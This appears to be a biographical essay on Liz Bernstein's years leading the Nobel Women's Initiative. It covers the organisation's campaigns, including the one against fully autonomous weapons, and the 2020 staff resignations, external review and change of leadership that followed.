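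She used the term "human security" to mean security centred on people rather than states. Her remarks on Burma and Sudan show what this involves, though she did not develop the idea in general terms. In Burma, she said, the army had destroyed more than 3,000 villages since 1996 and recruited an estimated 70,000 children as soldiers. In Sudan, the government was spending most of its oil revenue on helicopters and weapons for the war in Darfur. These purchases increased security in the sense of the state's safety, but the state was the main danger to the people in the villages. She blamed China in both cases, for selling arms to Burma and for financing Sudan's government through the oil trade, and thought it was protecting its own economic interests.

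She reasoned about disarmament much as she had about landmines. She called cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, "unacceptable weapons", citing the harm they did to civilians after they were dropped. By her figures, Israel had dropped four million of the small bombs on Lebanon in 2006, and about a million still lay there unexploded. She welcomed the negotiations that led to a treaty against cluster bombs in 2008, and a new campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. She did not address the usual argument for nuclear weapons, that they deter attack, which has no close parallel for landmines.

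On women and peace, she argued that women already do a great deal to prevent and survive violence, that most of this work goes unacknowledged, and that publicizing it would inspire others and strengthen the case for giving women a larger role. She did not suggest that women are more peaceful than men.

Conferences, films and famous visitors make sense if the main obstacle is that nobody notices these women, but they help less when governments know about the women and leave them out anyway. The laureates complained of this in their 2015 annual report, writing that governments paid "lip service" to women's role in peace but gave token sums, and that women had been left out of talks on Syria and Yemen.

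### The campaign against killer robots

The NWI's closest link to Bernstein's earlier work was a campaign against fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Unlike armed drones, where a person still decides whether to fire, these weapons would select and attack targets without a human decision. The NWI co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in April 2013 and demands a treaty against developing, producing or using such weapons. By late 2014 the campaign had 54 member organisations in 25 countries, according to the NWI's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*.

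In November 2013, seven months after the launch, the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, where the landmine talks had failed, agreed to hold informal talks on killer robots. On the eve of the first talks, in Geneva in May 2014, the NWI's laureates issued a statement with other peace prize winners. Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) counts more than twenty signatories, including Desmond Tutu, F. W. de Klerk, Lech Wałęsa and the ICBL itself. The signatories warned of a new arms race and argued that leaving the killing to machines might make it easier to go to war and shift the burden of fighting onto civilians.

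Williams delivered the statement in Geneva. In *Foreign Policy* that June, she also wrote that the weapons would remove human judgment and compassion from decisions to kill. She objected, too, that all eighteen experts invited to address the governments were men. Organisers had privately told some men in the campaign that there were no suitable women. Campaigners responded by compiling lists of women who worked in the field, much as the NWI later did for journalists.

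Much of this came from the landmine campaign. Like that campaign, the new coalition brought together independent organisations, asked for a complete ban instead of rules on use, and wanted to stigmatise the weapon. Its supporters also remembered that the landmine treaty had been negotiated outside the United Nations. Williams later argued that a treaty on killer robots would have to be negotiated the same way unless the convention changed course dramatically.

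However, campaigners against fully autonomous weapons lacked the landmine campaign's strongest evidence, which was hospital records and amputees who could speak to diplomats. The weapons did not yet exist in 2014, according to a notice republished by TRANSCEND, a peace network. Campaigners therefore had to argue from what the weapons might do and rely on the laureates' reputation to make up for some of the missing evidence. But starting early let them act before armies came to depend on the weapons.

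Bernstein's contribution to this is unknown. She was the NWI's executive director when it helped found the coalition, and few people had more experience running this kind of campaign, so it would be surprising if she had no part in it. But the coalition and the NWI both put Williams forward to speak on the subject, and Bernstein has made no known public statement about autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a treaty, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The convention's 128 member countries will instead keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*).

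## Staff resignations, the external review and Bernstein's departure

In 2019, when Bernstein had run the NWI for thirteen years, the Canadian Council for International Co-operation gave her its Karen Takacs Award, named after a former chair of the Council who died in 2015. The award goes each year to someone who has made a difference to women's lives around the world by working collaboratively. The Council credited Bernstein with leading the NWI in building strong relationships with grassroots women's organisations in the Global South. Bernstein wrote in reply that Takacs had taught her a great deal, "especially about polite Canadian collaboration".

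The award is good evidence of Bernstein's reputation among Canadian aid groups, but it provides little evidence of what the NWI was like as a workplace, because the Council's announcement covers her work with other organisations, not how she managed staff.

The Council also said that Bernstein, who lived in Ottawa, had co-founded Ecology Ottawa, a local environmental group, and was president of the Lowertown Community Association, a residents' group in the city centre. It did not describe what she did in either role. Frith's *A message from the new President of the Lowertown Community Association* describes the association's volunteers as working on planning, heritage, housing and homelessness, and on the regional traffic that runs through the neighbourhood along King Edward Avenue.

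Bernstein, who was still running the NWI, took on another international campaign, apparently in the same year. The NWI and three other women's groups had launched Korea Peace Now!, which seeks women's participation in the peace process and a peace agreement to formally end the Korean War, where fighting stopped in 1953 with only an armistice. Korea Peace Now! announced Bernstein as co-coordinator with Christine Ahn of Women Cross DMZ, another of the founding groups.

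### The resignations

The five employees and two consultants who resigned in July 2020 were probably a large share of the people working for the NWI. The laureates called their departure an "enormous loss".

In their joint resignation, the seven wrote that the NWI needed "profound organizational reforms" to live up to its own values. They asked for transparency, equity and inclusivity, and for a commitment to "uproot embedded patriarchal practices". They had raised their concerns and proposed solutions several times, "with all levels of leadership", before deciding to leave. By their account, the organisation had not addressed the concerns openly, and there had been attempts to "devalue and diminish our voices". Oppenheim (2020), in *Nobel Women's Initiative leaders 'profoundly shaken' as seven staff step down*, adds that they spoke out to protect future staff and women activists.

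Feminists often use "patriarchal" for a top-down way of exercising power, whatever the sex of the people at the top. The seven probably meant something like this when they applied the word to the NWI, which women had founded and led, since the laureates later blamed its "hierarchical systems".

The published passages contain no incidents, dates or names. Leadership at the NWI had at least two levels, the laureates on the board and the executive director who ran the office under them, and the passages do not distinguish between the two.

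In August, 34 former employees, consultants and interns signed a letter supporting the seven. The Nobel Women's Initiative (NWI) later published extracts. The signatories wrote that many of them had raised concerns over the years about their own well-being or that of colleagues. Many had felt they had no safe way to describe the problems fully, and some who did so "faced repercussions". They acknowledged that the NWI had taken some action at the time, but thought its culture and structure needed reform. They also regretted not having spoken out more themselves.

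This letter makes it hard to attribute the resignations to one bad year or one quarrel. It is less clear how common the signatories' experience was, because the NWI had employed people for fourteen years and had also taken on interns, and there is no public figure for how many former workers did not sign.

The five laureates then on the board were Ebadi, Menchú Tum, Gbowee, Karman and Williams. They told the press that the resignations had left them "profoundly shaken and saddened". They said they had known of "organisational challenges" but had not recognised how deeply these affected the staff. They promised to overhaul the NWI's leadership, governance and personnel practices.

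Oppenheim reported on 7 August that the laureates had already set up an external review. However, the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Media Release* (2021) dates the review's commissioning to December 2020. The laureates probably decided on a review in the summer and then took several months to choose someone to do it.

### Bernstein's departure

They chose a consultancy called Community Resource Exchange. The NWI announced the choice in December, the same month its two co-executive directors left. Nobel Women's Initiative's *Welcome Tania Principe, Interim Executive Director* (2021) mentions both events in one sentence, without naming the directors or explaining why they left. Bernstein was presumably one of them, since she had led the organisation from the start and left at the end of that year. It is unclear when the NWI split the post between two people.

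No published source gives a reason for Bernstein's departure. She left five months after the resignations, but that does not establish that they caused her to leave. The review's findings cannot have been the reason, because the consultants had only just started.

On 25 January 2021 the Nobel Women's Initiative published the laureates' farewell message to Bernstein. They wrote that her "indefatigable leadership" had turned an idea into worldwide support for feminist peacebuilding, and that under her guidance the NWI had formed lasting relationships with women's movements on every continent. They called her "fiercely principled and driven" and praised her understanding of how diplomacy, advocacy and activism fit together. They described her departure only as "moving on" and welcomed the organisation's "transition and renewal", without mentioning the resignations.

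The NWI announced Tania Principe as interim executive director on the same day. Principe was a feminist and disability rights activist who had advised institutions on gender equality and inclusion since 2018. The board gave her six months to work on the NWI's internal practices, policies and culture while keeping its programmes going. This suggests that the laureates already accepted that the NWI had a problem with its culture and intended to address it before the consultants confirmed it.

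### The external review

The NWI released the review on 12 August 2021. The NWI's *Findings of the Independent External Review 2021* gives the review's title as *Reckoning & Repair as a Feminist Effort*. The review focused particularly on the events of 2020.

Community Resource Exchange identified five common themes, which the Nobel Women's Initiative lists on its website. The first two are a "toxic, top-down, patriarchal culture" and "emotional, psychological, and racially-charged harm to staff". The other three are constant insecurity about jobs and pay, weak infrastructure, and inconsistent and conflicting values among the board and leadership.

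Insecure jobs and weak infrastructure are common in small organisations that depend on grants. The fall in the NWI's income in the mid-2010s may partly explain why it had these problems, but it happened too long before the review for this to be certain. A lack of money does not explain the finding that staff were harmed.

The reference to race goes further than anything in the published parts of the resignation letter. To explain the review's concepts, the NWI links to material on "white supremacy culture". Some anti-racism trainers use this term for workplace habits such as perfectionism, defensiveness and the hoarding of power, which they believe disadvantage people who are not white. The term is contested, partly because many of these habits have no obvious connection with race. Some of the review's criticism may therefore concern how the NWI operated rather than deliberate prejudice,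 though the finding that staff were harmed does not depend on what anyone intended.

The consultants made fifteen recommendations, the first of which was "believe the women". This addresses the seven's complaint that nobody had listened to them, and it implies that the consultants found the staff's accounts credible. It is reasonable advice to an employer that has been ignoring complaints, but less helpful for deciding between conflicting accounts, particularly in an organisation whose leaders were also women.

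The NWI did not dispute the findings. Williams and Gbowee gave its apology in *Findings of the Independent External Review*, a statement they signed as former co-chairs of the board. They wrote that in creating the NWI they had not looked beyond the hierarchical structures they knew, and that a gap had then grown between the values it promoted in public and those it practised in the office. They said they should have acted sooner and had "failed to hear and appropriately respond to those who reached out".

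This was a fuller admission than the laureates had made a year earlier, in August 2020, when they said they had not recognised how serious the problems were. Williams and Gbowee now accepted that people had come to them and that they had not responded properly. They wrote about their own failings and did not mention the executive directors.

The apology is fairly strong evidence, even though an organisation has good reasons to apologise after a public dispute, because it needs to keep its donors and hire new staff. Two well-known women conceded that a board they had chaired had let its employees down, when they could have used much vaguer words.

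The farewell message and the review give very different impressions of the NWI, but they do not contradict each other. The laureates praised Bernstein's work for women's movements around the world, while the consultants examined how the NWI treated the people who worked for it. Williams and Gbowee more or less said that the organisation had done well at the first and badly at the second.

The laureates' farewell message shows that they still thought highly of Bernstein's public work after the resignations, or at least wanted to say so. But people seldom criticise a departing colleague in a farewell, and the laureates wrote this one more than six months before the review came out, so it is not a verdict on the staff's complaints either way.

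The review is much better evidence about the workplace, because outsiders carried it out and their conclusions embarrassed the organisation that had hired them. Bernstein had led the NWI since 2006, but its public statements about the review do not name her or divide responsibility between the board, the two directors and anyone else. The statements therefore cannot support any claim about how she personally treated staff. Bernstein has made no known public reply to the resignations or the review.

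### New leadership

On the day the review came out, the laureates handed the board over to four interim members. Aruna Rao, the founder of Gender at Work, an international network on gender equality, became chair. The others were Roberta Clarke, a lawyer who had run regional offices for the United Nations women's agency; Sarah Jewell, the director of an American foundation linked to Gbowee; and Dildar Kaya, who worked on mental health and women's rights in Iraqi Kurdistan. In *Message from the Interim Board of the Nobel Women's Initiative*, Rao, Clarke and colleagues (2021) made repair their first priority, invited anyone the NWI had harmed to contact them, and promised a progress report in six months.

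The NWI called this board independent, and the laureates did give up their power to make decisions for the organisation. But they also picked the four new members, two of whom already had ties to them or to the NWI. Jewell's foundation shared its name and origins with one that Gbowee had set up in Liberia, and Kaya took part in the NWI's mentorship programme in 2021.

A permanent board and a new executive director followed in June 2022. The Nobel Women's Initiative's *A new Executive Director and a new Board for a new era* introduced Maria Butler, an Irish lawyer who had spent twelve years at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, one of the NWI's partners in the Korean campaign. Butler would work from Geneva, and the office would stay in Ottawa. Rao remained chair and Kaya kept her seat. The new members were the Congolese activist Julienne Lusenge; Anne Marie Goetz, an academic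 and former UN official; and Ertha Doliscar, a finance director at the aid agency CARE Canada.

None of the five was a laureate. Under the new arrangement, the board governs and the laureates use their fame to draw attention to women working for peace. This deals with a weakness of the old structure, in which the laureates were the NWI's founders, public face and board all at once. An employee who wanted to go over the director's head had to complain to a Nobel Prize winner, which must have been hard, especially for an intern.

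The separation seems to have lasted. The NWI's 2025 *Acknowledgements and Gratitude* still lists Butler as executive director and names seven board members, none of them laureates. In the same year, the NWI went through what its *Letter from the Chair* describes as a structured process on "team health, alignment, and organizational culture". Both documents come from the NWI and show that it has kept working on the problem, but only its staff could say whether the office is now a better place to work.

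Bernstein is no longer president of the Lowertown Community Association. Frith succeeded Sylvie Bigras, who had been president for five years. There is no known reliable account of Bernstein's work since 2021.
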